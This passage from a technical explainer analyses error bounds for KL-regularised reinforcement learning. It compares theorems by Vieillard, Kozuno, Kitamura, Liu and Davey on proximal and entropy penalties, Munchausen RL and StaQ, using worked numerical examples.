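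Vieillard and colleagues apply this identity to h_k twice, once with the best policy and once with the learned one, and subtract the results. The learned policy maximises h_k plus a small entropy bonus, so the best policy's residual is at most the learned policy's residual plus that bonus. They then only need to bound the learned policy's residual.

The telescoping sum that connects the penalty to Speedy Q-learning gives it exactly. Let T̃ be an evaluation pass under the learned policy with the shrinking entropy bonus. Then

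$$\tilde T h_k-h_k=\frac{1}{k+1}\Big(q_{k+1}-q_0-\sum_{j=1}^{k+1}\varepsilon_j+\gamma\lambda\ln|A|\Big)$$

Everything on the right is divided by the number of updates, so the errors become an average, and the first estimate, the last estimate and the starting entropy become the start-up term. The error term is linear in the horizon because the residual passes through the inverse only once for each policy. Ordinary value iteration has no comparable formula. Its residual depends on how much the last estimate differs from the one before it, and fluctuating errors can make that difference as large as 2ε/(1−γ).

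The argument requires finitely many states and actions, a uniform initial policy, and a single pass per evaluation. Vieillard and colleagues leave open the case of several passes per update.

They also assume that no estimate q_k exceeds r_max/(1−γ) in size. Without errors this holds automatically, and with errors a program can enforce it by clipping the estimates. They call the assumption mild because any effect of clipping counts as part of ε_k. But if a true value lies near the upper limit, clipping lowers the estimates above the limit and leaves the low ones unchanged, so errors that would have averaged to zero are biased downward instead.

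The most restrictive assumption is that the program computes each new policy exactly. It can do this with a table of values and a few actions, but a neural network that only approximates the new policy adds an error that the theorem does not include. The reviewer who accepted the slower rate suggested experiments that compute the policy exactly from the values of all the actions, to test whether the policy step or the evaluation causes the observed effects. Vieillard and colleagues explain that this exact computation would require storing all the past networks.

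### Two versions of the same theorem

Kitamura and colleagues restate the theorem with a much smaller role for λ:

$$\|q_*-q_{\pi_{k+1}}\| \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac1k\Big(\Big\|\sum_{j=1}^{k}\varepsilon_j\Big\|+2q_{\max}+\gamma\lambda\ln|A|\Big)$$

where q_max is the largest size of any estimate. With q_max = 10 and the other numbers as before, the start-up term falls to 1 after the following numbers of updates:

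| λ | Original statement | Restatement |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 1 | 955 | 425 |
| 10 | 5,946 | 650 |
| 100 | 55,852 | 2,896 |

In the original, raising λ from 1 to 10 multiplies the number of updates by 6.2. In the restatement, it multiplies it by 1.5.

The two appendices follow the same argument almost to the end. Both reach a sum of two estimates and an entropy term, and this sum is at most 2r_max/(1−γ) + γλ ln|A|. Vieillard and colleagues then replace this bound with the larger but simpler expression 2(r_max + λ ln|A|)/(1−γ), which raises the multiplier on λ ln|A| from γ to 2/(1−γ), or from 0.9 to 20 in the example. Both papers' final bounds are correct, but Kitamura and colleagues keep the entropy term separate, which makes their bound tighter and λ's own contribution linear in the horizon.

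Both proofs could be tightened further. The entropy term appears twice, once through the best policy and once through the learned one. The second time, it appears as the learned policy's entropy minus the uniform policy's entropy, which is never positive, so the proof could drop it. The start-up term would then fall to 1 after 413 updates with λ = 1 and 525 with λ = 10. If the first estimate is zero everywhere instead of arbitrary, both numbers drop by another 200.

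Such constants are therefore a poor guide to how long a real run takes. The required number of updates for λ = 10 ranges from 325 to 5,946 depending on how carefully someone does the algebra, even though the algorithm is the same. For DPP, which is close to the same method, the error-free bound of Azar and colleagues gives about 7,450 updates with λ = 1 and 9,700 with λ = 10. A bound has to cover the worst problem and the worst starting estimate, and most runs will do better. The comparison with ordinary value iteration needs the same caution, since a larger upper bound does not prove a larger loss. The forms of the terms are more informative than their constants. The penalised start-up term shrinks like 1/k and grows in proportion to λ, and the error term contains an average that λ does not affect.

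### Why the bound is lowest for the smallest coefficient

λ appears only in the numerator of the start-up term, so lowering it always lowers the bound. The bound therefore gives no positive λ that best balances faster learning against accuracy. Azar and colleagues' bound for DPP is also lowest at λ = 0.

This is odd for a theorem meant to explain why the penalty helps, but it agrees with the equal weights derived earlier. Adding a penalty gives the whole benefit in the error term, and making the penalty larger doesn't improve that term further.

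Taken literally, the bound suggests making λ as small as possible but not zero. At zero, the penalised and averaging updates no longer match, and only the averaging update keeps the benefit. The penalised update becomes ordinary value iteration, whose error term in the example was 9. Azar and colleagues note that the same happens to the two-loop procedure from which they derived DPP.

Rounding tiny probabilities to zero can cause trouble well before λ gets there. In 32-bit arithmetic, it happens once an action is behind by roughly 100λ in summed estimates, so with λ = 0.001 a deficit of 0.1 is enough. Storing logarithms avoids this, but a neural network that only approximates the policy has a related problem. Probabilities of 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻⁴⁰ are almost indistinguishable when fitting a network, though they represent deficits that differ by 46λ. The bound is thus lowest where its assumption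 of an exact policy step is hardest to satisfy. Storing the running average directly is a safer way to get averaging with a tiny λ.

Experiments also give a reason not to choose the smallest λ. Vieillard and colleagues tested the bound on 100 randomly generated problems with 30 states, four actions and γ = 0.9. Each action led to one of four possible next states, and a tenth of the states gave a reward. Each update sampled one next state for every state and action, so the errors were random and averaged to zero. Over 800 updates, ordinary value iteration failed to converge, while the penalised scheme converged, as the theorem predicts. Larger coefficients slowed convergence, which also fits the theorem, but made it "a bit more stable". Vieillard and colleagues say that their bound does not explain the added stability, and suggest that it occurs because the policy changes less between updates.

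The effect of a single estimate on the policy supports their suggestion. If one estimate favors action A over action B by an extra 0.5, the odds of A against B grow by a factor of 148 with λ = 0.1 and by 5% with λ = 10. When two actions have nearly equal averages, the policy with the small coefficient can switch from one to the other after a single noisy estimate. The bound does not reflect this difference in how much the policy fluctuates, because it depends only on the average error, which is the same in both runs, and the worst harm that error could do.

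Larger or rarer errors make this more visible. Kitamura and colleagues ran the penalised scheme in small random mazes and added an error at every hundredth update, drawn uniformly between 0 and 100. The scheme oscillated without converging when the coefficient was small, while larger coefficients let it reach the best policy, but much more slowly. This result does not contradict the theorem, because the errors were never negative and so could not cancel as the convergence argument requires. But it shows that choosing λ from the bound alone could be a bad mistake.

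The theorem also takes the errors as given. Vieillard and colleagues say they do not analyse how to control them, which depends on the data and on how the program represents the values. When a program learns only from the actions it takes, a larger λ could therefore reduce the error term by keeping the policy from abandoning an action too early, and the formula would not include this benefit.

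## The error bound when a second penalty is added

With the proximal penalty alone, the bound gets worse as λ grows, so it gives no reason to choose a large coefficient. But when an entropy bonus or a fixed-reference penalty of strength τ is added, each update multiplies the weight of old estimates by β = λ/(λ+τ). This factor affects both parts of the bound, because a higher β lets more random errors cancel but slows early convergence.

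### Ordinary value iteration with smoothed errors

A permanent entropy bonus keeps the policy from converging to the one with the highest reward. Vieillard and colleagues therefore measure the shortfall on a changed objective, reward plus τ times entropy. Write q_*^τ for the best achievable values on this objective and q^τ_π for the values of policy π. Their Theorem 2 gives

$$\|q_*^\tau-q^\tau_{\pi_{k+1}}\| \;\le\; \frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big((1-\gamma)\sum_{j=1}^{k}\gamma^{k-j}\|E_j^\beta\|\Big)+g^2(k)$$

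where the superscript in g² is a label, not a power, and

$$E_j^\beta=(1-\beta)\sum_{i=1}^{j}\beta^{\,j-i}\varepsilon_i,\qquad g^2(k)=\gamma^k\Big(1+\frac{1-\beta}{1-\gamma}\Big)\sum_{j=0}^{k}\Big(\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\Big)^{j}\,\frac{r_{\max}+\tau\ln|A|}{1-\gamma}$$

E_j^β is a moving average of the errors, with the same fading weights that the estimates have in h_k, so positive and negative errors within the memory can cancel. (The proof in the appendix arrives at twice this g², and its last line drops the factor of two. The calculations below use the doubled version.)

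The bound has this form because of how h_k develops. The telescoping argument from the previous theorem now gives

$$h_{k+1}=T^{\tau}_{\pi_{k+1}}h_k+E^\beta_{k+1}+\beta^{k+1}\big(h_0-T^{\tau}_{\pi_0}h_{-1}\big),\qquad h_{-1}=0$$

where T^τ is an evaluation pass that includes the entropy bonus. So h_k goes through ordinary value iteration, except that each pass adds a smoothed error instead of a raw one. The rest of the proof follows the usual analysis of value iteration, which is why the squared horizon returns.

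The start-up term combines two kinds of forgetting. Value iteration forgets its first estimate at the rate γ^k, and the moving average forgets its own beginning at the rate β^k. The sum in g² works out to

$$\gamma^k\sum_{j=0}^{k}\Big(\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\Big)^j=\frac{\beta^{k+1}-\gamma^{k+1}}{\beta-\gamma}$$

so the larger of β and γ sets the long-run rate. If they are equal, the sum is (k+1)γ^k. In every case the start-up term eventually shrinks faster than the 1/k of the proximal penalty alone. Vieillard and colleagues compare this with an analysis of a related algorithm by Lior Shani and colleagues, in which an entropy bonus improves the rate from 1/√k to 1/k.

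The theorem assumes that the evaluation step includes both the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. Vieillard and colleagues warn that when the entropy bonus is the only term, an algorithm that uses it to choose the policy but omits it from evaluation may have several fixed points, so the result could depend on where the run started.

### Noise against speed

For independent errors, the variance factor (1−β)/(1+β) equals τ/(2λ+τ). Its square root is the fraction of a single error's standard deviation that remains in h_k.

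When a whole answer counts as one action, its reward r is exact and constant, and training starts from the fixed reference, the moving average after n updates is (1−βⁿ)r. The policy's log-odds have then moved a fraction 1−βⁿ of the way from the reference to the final policy.

| λ/τ | β | Noise left in the average | Updates to cover 90% of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 58% | 4 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 23% | 22 |
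| 99 | 0.99 | 7% | 230 |
| 999 | 0.999 | 2% | 2,302 |

Going from β = 0.9 to β = 0.99 takes about ten times as many updates and divides the noise by about 3.2, the square root of ten. A larger batch can reduce the noise by about as much. With β = 0.9 and ten independent scores per update instead of one, the noise falls to 7.3% of a single score's, and 22 updates use 220 scores. With β = 0.99 and one score per update, it falls to 7.1%, and 230 updates use 230 scores. In this simple case, the penalty makes no better use of the scores than a larger batch does, and the choice mainly affects how many times the policy changes.

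In a problem with several steps, γ also matters. Take the example from the previous section, with 30 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, r_max = 1 and errors of +0.05 or −0.05, and suppose τ is close to zero. Theorem 2 then gives:

| β | Passes until the start-up term is at most 1 | Typical error term by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 77 | about 6 |
| 0.99 | 547 | about 2 |

Raising β from 0 to 0.9 adds only 25 passes, because value iteration alone needs most of the total anyway. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds another 470. The initial phase takes many more passes once β exceeds γ.

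The proximal penalty alone still does better over a long run. With λ = 1 and τ = 0, its whole bound falls below the bound for β = 0.9 after about 160 passes and then tends to zero. With a second penalty, the error term levels off instead. Part of this difference comes from the squared horizon in Theorem 2, which later work partly removes.

With β = 0.9, a single error of size 1 in the latest pass adds 2 to the bound, compared with 18 in ordinary value iteration. But the error stays in the moving average for several passes, and each of those averages feeds into the next evaluation, so its contribution rises to 7.7 after about nine passes. It then fades, falling to 0.006 after 99 passes.

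Vieillard and colleagues tested the trade-off on the same set-up of random problems as before, fixing τ at 0.001 and varying β. With higher β, the runs ended closer to the optimum but improved more slowly at first, as the theorem predicts. They chose a small τ because a large one would have made the regularised optimum almost uniform, so the runs, which start from the uniform policy, would have begun close to it. Since they measured the gap on the regularised objective, their curves don't show any reward lost to the entropy bonus itself.

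### A lag that fades and a pull that stays

Even without noise, the policy can fall short of the best one for two reasons. The first is lag, which occurs because the moving average h_k still contains old estimates. The estimates in h_k have an average age of β/(1−β) = λ/τ updates, which is 9 for β = 0.9 and 99 for β = 0.99. If an action's exact value rises by 0.01 per update, h_k eventually trails it by 0.09 for β = 0.9 and by 0.99 for β = 0.99. Once the value stops changing, each update multiplies the lag by β, so it shrinks toward zero.

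The second is the permanent pull of τ towards the uniform policy or the fixed reference, which no amount of training removes. For entropy, the lost reward is at most

$$\frac{\tau\ln|A|}{1-\gamma}$$

The policy that maximises reward plus the bonus scores at least as high on that combined objective as the policy that maximises reward alone. Its bonus is at most τ ln|A| per step, so its total reward can be lower by at most the total bonus it could collect. With four actions and γ = 0.9, this limit is 1.39 for τ = 0.1 and 0.014 for τ = 0.001.

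The same argument applies to a fixed reference μ when the action is a complete answer. The bound becomes τ ln(1/μ(y*)), where μ(y*) is the reference model's probability of giving the best answer. If that probability is one in a million, τ = 0.1 can lower the reward by up to 1.38, so the penalty can have a large effect when the reference model rarely gives good answers.

The actual loss is often smaller than the bound. With exact values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 and a uniform reference, a coefficient of τ = 1 reduces expected reward by 0.16, while the bound is 1.10. With τ = 0.1, the loss is 0.03 and the bound is 0.11.

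The proximal penalty causes only the lag, since λ does not change where an error-free run ends up. In the earlier example, A is better than B by 0.2, both start at 50%, and τ is 0.1, so A's final probability is 88%. With λ = 0.9, A's probability reaches 86% after 22 updates. With λ = 9.9, it is only 60% after 22 updates and takes 230 to reach 86%.

The lag's effect on the policy depends on τ as well as β. If τ is 0.001 and λ is 0.099, β is still 0.99, but the probability of A reaches 88% after one update and 98% after two. The moving average has then covered only 2% of the distance to its final value, but dividing it by such a small τ makes the policy choose A almost every time. So with constant, exact rewards for whole answers, the slow start nearly disappears as τ and λ both shrink.

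It doesn't disappear when the program makes several decisions in a row, because early estimates depend on wrong values for later states. A tiny τ then makes the policy almost always choose the top action in an outdated ranking, until newer estimates replace it. This is why g² depends strongly on β but barely on τ.

### The advice to choose β and shrink τ

In Vieillard and colleagues' bound, the target on the left side depends on τ, while the right side depends almost entirely on β. They therefore suggest setting τ to a very small value and choosing λ to give the desired β. For β = 0.99, λ has to be 99 times τ, so lowering τ from 0.001 to 0.0001 means lowering λ from 0.099 to 0.0099. This cuts the permanent pull to a tenth without changing the noise in h_k or the rate at which old estimates fade.

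A calculation supports the advice as long as every action gets a new estimate at each update. Suppose again that A is better by 0.2, that the noise in each estimate of this difference has a standard deviation of 0.6, and that β = 0.9. When τ is 0.1, the policy gives B an average probability of about 18%. As τ tends to zero, the average falls to 7%, because the policy then chooses B only when noise in the moving average has reversed the ranking.

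But when the program learns only from its own choices, a policy with a tiny τ collects almost no data on A while B is ahead. A larger entropy bonus keeps both actions in use. Vieillard and colleagues say their analysis does not cover this exploration benefit.

They also leave out the possibility that entropy makes the policy easier to optimise, because the theorem assumes an exact policy step. For a softmax policy trained by gradient steps, the gradient on an action's score is proportional to that action's current probability. An action with a probability of 0.001 therefore gets only a very weak push upwards, even if it is the best one. An entropy bonus can stop the probability from falling that low.

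The theorem also doesn't show any benefit from entropy alone. With λ = 0 there is no averaging, and the bound is essentially that of ordinary value iteration. Vieillard and colleagues therefore present their result as a reason to add a proximal penalty if the entropy bonus is useful for something else.

### Tying β to the discount

The advice leaves open which β to choose. Kozuno, Yang and colleagues (2022) give two answers, both of which depend on γ, in *KL-Entropy-Regularized RL with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*. They assume a generative model, meaning a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. They count the samples needed to find, with high probability, a policy whose values are within a tolerance Δ of the best.

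For |S| states and |A| actions, earlier work had shown that in the worst case every algorithm needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3\Delta^2}$$

samples. An algorithm that needs no more than this, apart from constants, is called minimax optimal. Kozuno and colleagues prove that the scheme with both penalties achieves it up to logarithmic factors when Δ is small enough. They let λ and τ tend to zero with β fixed, which is the limit of the advice above, and note that small positive coefficients also work.

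Kozuno and colleagues first set β = γ, which makes the memory as long as the horizon. The guarantee then applies when the program works back through the whole sequence of policies, as in Scherrer and Lesner's method. They then set β = 1 − (1−γ)², which makes the memory as long as the square of the horizon. With this setting, the guarantee applies to the last policy alone, so the program doesn't have to store the others. They add, without giving the proof, that the proximal penalty alone is also nearly minimax optimal, but only for a much smaller gap.

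| β | Memory | λ/τ when γ = 0.9 | Passes needed, roughly | Largest Δ when γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ | horizon | 9 | horizon | 0.32 |
| 1 − (1−γ)² | horizon² | 99 | horizon² | 0.1 |
| 1 (τ = 0) | whole run | no limit | horizon²/Δ | 0.01 |

With γ = 0.9, the two settings are 0.9 and 0.99. With γ = 0.99, they are 0.99 and 0.9999, and λ must be 99 or 9,999 times τ. A ratio that suits one discount factor is therefore much too small or too large for another.

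The entropy bonus helps by reducing the number of passes. For the same total number of samples, the program can draw more in each pass, which makes each value estimate less noisy. The setting β = γ uses about as many passes as the horizon is long, with 1/((1−γ)²Δ²) samples per state and action in each pass. The other setting multiplies the number of passes by the horizon and divides the samples per pass by the same factor.

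The last policy needs the longer memory because raw errors also affect it. Using the notation of Theorem 2, the analysis by Kozuno and colleagues bounds the error part of its shortfall by

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\|E_k^\beta\|+\frac{2(1-\beta)}{(1-\gamma)^2}\max_j\big(\|\varepsilon_j\|+\|E_j^\beta\|\big)$$

The smoothed error is multiplied by only a linear horizon factor. The second term still has a squared horizon factor, but it is also multiplied by 1−β, and setting β = 1 − (1−γ)² makes these two factors cancel exactly. The second term is absent for the policy that works back through the earlier policies, so β = γ is enough.

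This bound clearly improves on Theorem 2. In the example with 30 states and β = 0.99, the error part for the last policy falls from about 2 to about 0.3, and the start-up term reaches 1 after 308 passes instead of 547. With β = 0.9, the error part falls from about 6 to about 2, or to about 0.6 if the program uses the sequence of policies. Much of the squared horizon in Theorem 2 therefore came from the proof rather than the algorithm.

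Even so, this improvement alone does not reduce the sample count's dependence on the horizon to cubic. That also requires a tighter bound on the noise from the random next state. The discounted standard deviations of the next state's value add up to at most √2 times the horizon to the power 1.5 along a policy's path, because the policy cannot face the largest deviation at every step. Assuming that it did would give the horizon squared, since a single deviation can be as large as the horizon. The number of samples grows with the square of the noise, so the tighter bound saves one factor of the horizon. By comparison, ordinary Q-learning needs a number of samples proportional to the fourth power of the horizon just to find near-optimal values.

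These results show how the sample count grows, not how to set up a real run. With 30 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, Δ = 0.1 and a 5% allowance for failure, β = γ requires about 141 passes with 155,000 samples per state-action pair in each, even if the unknown constants have their lowest permitted value of 1. Under the same assumptions, β = 0.99 requires 2,305 passes with 18,300 samples per pair in each. Kozuno and colleagues acknowledge that other minimax-optimal methods work for a wider range of gaps, and they don't know whether their narrower range comes from the algorithm or from their proof.

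The experiments used far fewer samples. On 1,000 random problems with eight states, two actions and γ = 0.9, they drew one sample per state and action in each pass and compared several values of β. The error kept falling with β = 1 but levelled off with lower values, and only a sufficiently high β brought the policy close to the best one.

They then fixed β at 0.99 and varied the number of samples per pass. More samples lowered the final error but slowed early learning, measured by total samples used. Going from five to ten samples per pass did not noticeably reduce the final error and still slowed early learning. So the best β depends on the batch size, and a program that already draws large batches gains less from a long memory.

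### When the values share parameters

The results so far assume a table with a separate entry for every state and action. *Regularization and Variance-Weighted Regression Achieves Minimax Optimality in Linear MDPs* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2023) replaces the table with a linear model, which estimates the value of each state and action as a weighted sum of its d known features. The paper again sets β = γ and uses the sequence of policies. The required number of samples is proportional to d²/((1−γ)³Δ²) for gaps Δ up to 1−γ, which matches the known lower limit up to logarithmic factors.

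This result requires changing how the program fits the weights. With ordinary least squares, the largest error among the fitted states and actions can affect the estimates everywhere, so one very unpredictable transition can spoil the values of the predictable ones. Kitamura and colleagues instead give each data point less weight when the value of its next state is more variable. The program first runs the scheme without this weighting, uses the result to estimate the variances, and then runs it again with the weighting. Without the weighting, their bound on the shortfall is larger by a factor of the square root of the horizon, even with the same β.

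Weighted and unweighted fits were compared on 300 random problems designed to be hard for linear methods. With weights computed from the exact variances and 100 samples per fitted pair in each pass, the final policy was very close to the best one. The unweighted fit left a larger gap, which shrank with 1,000 samples. A long memory averages errors over time, but it does not stop shared parameters from spreading an error across states.

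### When the second penalty is part of the goal

The advice to make τ tiny assumes that reward is all that matters. But someone training a language model may want it to stay close to the starting model, in which case the fixed-reference penalty is part of the goal. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, shows that a larger τ can then reduce the number of samples needed. The method he analyses has no proximal penalty. It estimates the transition probabilities from samples and computes the best regularised policy for the estimated problem. Apart from logarithmic factors and a minimum number of samples, it needs

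$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\Delta\,\max\{\Delta,\tau\}}$$

samples, where Δ is now a gap on the regularised objective. For small enough gaps, no method can do better in the worst case.

When τ is larger than Δ, halving the gap takes twice as many samples instead of four times as many, because τ makes the policy respond smoothly to errors in the values. An error of size e changes the log-odds by about e/τ. The loss on the regularised objective is τ times a KL divergence. For small changes, this divergence grows with the square of e/τ, so the loss is proportional to e²/τ. The bound in Theorem 2 doesn't reflect this advantage because it grows linearly with the errors.

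For example, with Δ = 0.01, the formula gives a tenth as many samples for τ = 0.1 as for a τ of 0.01 or less. But this reduction applies only to the regularised objective. With four actions and γ = 0.9, permanent regularisation at τ = 0.1 may lower the plain reward by up to 1.39. To keep that loss below 0.01, τ has to be about 0.0007, and the sample count is again proportional to 1/Δ². Liu points out that this agrees with the result of Kozuno and colleagues.

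A very large τ makes data unnecessary. Liu proves that the reference policy's value is within 1/(8τ(1−γ)³) of the best regularised value, a gap of at most 0.0125 when γ = 0.9 and τ = 10,000. The program reaches its target without samples only because the target is almost the same as the policy it started from.

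## Whether the errors cancel in neural networks

The error bounds rely on nearly independent errors and an exact policy step. Neural networks usually break both conditions, so the bounds alone can't show that averaging helps neural networks.

### Errors that carry over between updates

Each update usually starts from the previous network's weights, so if the old network overrated an action, the new one probably does too.

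Successive networks also learn from much the same data. Many programs keep recent transitions in a replay buffer and draw training batches from it at random. In the StaQ experiments of Davey and colleagues, the buffer held 50,000 transitions and the policy changed every 5,000 steps, so consecutive value estimates shared 90% of their data. In the Atari runs of Vieillard and colleagues, the buffer held a million transitions and the program refreshed its reference networks every 8,000 steps, so consecutive networks shared more than 99%.

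A simple model gives an idea of the cost. Suppose that errors one update apart have correlation ρ, errors two updates apart have correlation ρ², and so on. With a second penalty, the moving average then keeps this fraction of a single error's variance:

$$\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\cdot\frac{1+\beta\rho}{1-\beta\rho}$$

The first factor is the one for independent errors. Taking the square root gives the noise left in the average:

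| Correlation ρ | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 12% |
| 0.9 | 71% | 30% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 71% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

A memory averages out almost none of the error unless it is much longer than the time over which errors resemble each other. With the proximal penalty alone, the noise still goes to zero for any ρ below 1, but at ρ = 0.9 it takes about 19 times as many updates to reach a given level as at ρ = 0.

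ρ cannot be inferred from the share of common data, so the errors have to be measured. Davey and colleagues did this on Pendulum and MountainCar, two small control tasks, using a software library that can compute exact values for both. They trained a neural network to estimate the values, with 5,000 gradient steps per update, but computed the policy exactly. This isolates the first condition from the second. They set λ = 1 and τ = 0.03, which gave a β of 0.97 and a memory of about 34 updates. At each update, they subtracted the largest entry of the latest error from the largest entry of the weighted average of the last M errors.

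Over 50 seeds, this difference fell below zero during training, so the averaged error became smaller than the latest one. This is direct evidence that errors cancel to some extent in a neural network, but it doesn't show how much. Independent errors would leave the average at 12% of a single error, and errors with a correlation of 0.9 would leave it at 47%. The difference would be negative in both cases, and unlike a ratio, it doesn't distinguish them. It could also be negative without any cancellation if errors grow during training, because the average includes older, smaller errors.

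### A policy that is only fitted

As *Generalized Munchausen Reinforcement Learning using Tsallis KL Divergence* (2023) points out, a network may be unable to represent the exact new policy. Programs therefore train a second network, the actor, to come close to it. Let δ_k(a) be the resulting error in the log-probability of action a. Up to a constant that rescaling removes, the update becomes

$$\ln\pi_{k+1}(a)=\beta\ln\pi_k(a)+\frac{q_k(a)+(\lambda+\tau)\,\delta_k(a)}{\lambda+\tau}$$

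A fitting error of δ thus has the same effect on the policy as an estimation error of (λ+τ)δ. If τ is zero and the actor's log-probability for an action is 0.05 too high, the effect is the same as overestimating the action's value by 0.005 when λ is 0.1, but by 0.5 when λ is 10. With a large coefficient, the intended policy changes are so small that fitting errors can be much larger. This comparison somewhat overstates the problem, since a smaller change is probably easier to fit, but the theorems don't account for fitting errors at all.

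The next update starts from the fitted policy, so the fitting error stays in the sum with the other errors. Random fitting errors partly cancel, but systematic ones do not. Davey and colleagues cite a proof by Wenhao Zhan and colleagues that an inexact policy step can prevent the final policy from reaching the optimum even when the value estimates are exact.

Vieillard and colleagues knew that their theorem did not cover this case, and in 2020 they ran a large set of experiments to see what the penalty does anyway. They added an actor to DQN, left the other settings at the values that suited DQN, and tried three ways of making the policy step:

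- a "direct" version, which trains the actor by gradient steps on the penalised objective
- an "indirect" version, which computes the exact new policy at the sampled states and fits the actor to it
- an averaging version, which fits a network to the moving average h_k and takes a softmax of its output

They ran each version with and without the penalties in the evaluation step, over a grid of values for β and τ. On Cartpole, where the program balances a pole on a cart, they averaged ten seeds of 500,000 steps. On Asterix, an Atari game, they could run only three seeds of 50 million steps and a smaller grid.

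Most versions beat plain DQN over a wide range of settings. For a given τ, medium to large values of β usually did best. Too large a penalty hurt performance in some cases, such as the direct version on Asterix without an entropy bonus. The proximal penalty alone matched the best results of the penalty and entropy bonus together, especially in the direct and indirect versions, so the bonus may not be necessary. Including both terms in the evaluation step widened the range of good settings when τ was large and made little difference when τ was zero. The indirect version had the best result on both tasks by a small margin, but it was more sensitive to the settings than the direct one. Vieillard and colleagues found a similar pattern on Lunar Lander and two more Atari games.

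These grids are early evidence and don't settle why the penalty helped. Nobody measured the errors, and Vieillard and colleagues suggest that the penalty may also help exploration, since it keeps the policy random at first and less so later. Each cell of a grid records the average score over all of training, which favors fast learning and can hide a late collapse. The training curves show a late drop for the direct version on Atari when the evaluation step left out the penalties. The Atari results also use only three seeds per game, which is very few.

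### Storing the last M value functions

StaQ, which Davey and colleagues published in June 2025, does without an actor, because it computes the policy directly from the last M value networks. The policy step is then exact for the windowed average, and what remains is the effect of dropping old estimates. In log-probabilities, again up to a constant, the update is

$$\ln\pi_{k+1}=\beta\ln\pi_k+\frac{1}{\lambda+\tau}\Big[q_k+\frac{\beta^M}{1-\beta^M}\,(q_k-q_{k-M})\Big]$$

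The last term deletes the oldest estimate and gives its weight to the newest. Once the estimates settle, q_k and q_{k−M} agree and the term disappears. Davey and colleagues prove that, without evaluation errors, StaQ therefore converges exactly to the best policy for reward plus entropy, provided that M is large enough:

$$M>\frac{1}{\ln\beta}\,\ln\frac{(1-\gamma)^3}{(1+\gamma)(1-\gamma)^2+4(\gamma+\gamma^2)}$$

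This requires 84 networks when β and γ are both 0.9, and about 1,580 when both are 0.99. When there are evaluation errors, the bound contains an average of the last M errors, plus terms from the deletion, which shrink exponentially as M grows. Unlike the 2020 theorems, the analysis also covers programs that evaluate each policy fully before changing it and programs that leave the proximal penalty out of the evaluation.

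In practice far fewer networks were enough. Davey and colleagues trained on five MinAtar games for up to five million steps, or 1,000 updates, with 20 seeds per game. They used a discount of 0.99, multiplied all rewards by 100, and set λ to 20, equivalent to 0.2 on the original scale. The entropy bonus declined during training. In a game with four actions, their settings raise β from 0.93 to 0.99 and the memory from 15 to 70 updates.

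With M = 1, which amounts to no proximal penalty, training was sometimes unstable and performance could collapse. The gains from a larger M levelled off at around 100, where in most games StaQ matched the version that never deletes anything. With M = 300, the two were virtually indistinguishable. The weights explain this fairly well. At a memory of 70 updates, estimates more than 100 updates old have about 24% of the total weight, and those more than 300 updates old have about 1%.

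Changing M is a cleaner test than changing λ, because the weights always add up to 1/τ. A larger M makes the policy average more without changing how sharply it responds to a settled average. But it also makes the policy change more slowly, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of cancelled errors from that of steadier training data.

Davey's team also tested how much fitting the policy reduces performance. They trained actors on the same penalised objective, with the same evaluation method and other settings, so that only the policy step differed. The two versions with a proximal penalty scored between StaQ with M = 1 and StaQ with M = 50. An actor without the penalty scored below M = 1. The penalty therefore still helped a fitted policy, but fitting lost much of the gain from exact averaging. On some games, more gradient steps for the actor improved the results, as one would expect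 if poor fitting was the cause.

Storing the networks added little training time at this scale. On one game, training took 9.6 hours with M = 1, 10.5 hours with M = 300 and more than 13 hours with an actor. But the networks were tiny, and Davey and colleagues expect memory and running time to become a problem on full Atari games.

### One network for values and policy

Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist (2020), in *Munchausen Reinforcement Learning*, removed the fitting step without storing any old networks. They added a multiple of the policy's own log-probability to the reward. In the notation used so far, one network learns a quantity Ψ, and the policy is a softmax of it:

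$$\pi_{k+1}\propto\exp\Big(\frac{\Psi_k}{\lambda+\tau}\Big),\qquad \Psi_{k+1}=r+\lambda\ln\pi_{k+1}+\gamma P\big\langle\pi_{k+1},\,\Psi_k-(\lambda+\tau)\ln\pi_{k+1}\big\rangle$$

No KL penalty appears in these formulas, but a change of variables uncovers one, as *q-Munchausen Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows in a short derivation. Define q_k = Ψ_k − λ ln π_k. The softmax maximises the average of Ψ_k plus λ+τ times the entropy, and substituting Ψ_k = q_k + λ ln π_k gives

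$$\sum_a\pi(a)\Psi_k(a)+(\lambda+\tau)H(\pi)=\sum_a\pi(a)q_k(a)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)+\tau H(\pi)$$

The right side is the original penalised objective. The same substitution turns the formula for Ψ_{k+1} into an evaluation step with both penalties. Papers on the method write λ+τ as a single temperature and write β, the weight on the log-probability, as α. For example, a temperature of 0.03 and a weight of 0.9 mean λ = 0.027 and τ = 0.003. If the weight is 1, there is no entropy bonus, and the policy depends on the plain sum of all past estimates, as *Enforcing KL Regularization in General Tsallis Entropy Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Learning* (2022) notes.

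Ψ contains the old policy's log-probabilities, so that policy no longer needs its own network. If there are few enough actions to list, the program can compute the new policy exactly from one network's output. Vieillard and colleagues say that their bounds therefore apply directly. However, the network now has to learn the log-probability term as part of its target, and any mistake in learning it counts as evaluation error. The theorem allows such errors, but they cancel only if they are close to independent. They may not be, because the network still starts each update from its old weights and old data.

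The recursion is the same as in Conservative Value Iteration, apart from notation, so it has the same problem that Ψ can become very negative for bad actions. Implementations deal with this by clipping the log-probability term. The equivalence with the KL penalty then no longer holds exactly for actions whose log-probability is below the clipping limit.

Davey and colleagues compared DQN with and without the Munchausen term as part of their StaQ experiments, using ten seeds:

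| Task | DQN | DQN with the Munchausen term | StaQ, M = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix (MinAtar) | 21 | 32 | 49 |
| Breakout (MinAtar) | 29 | 41 | 44 |
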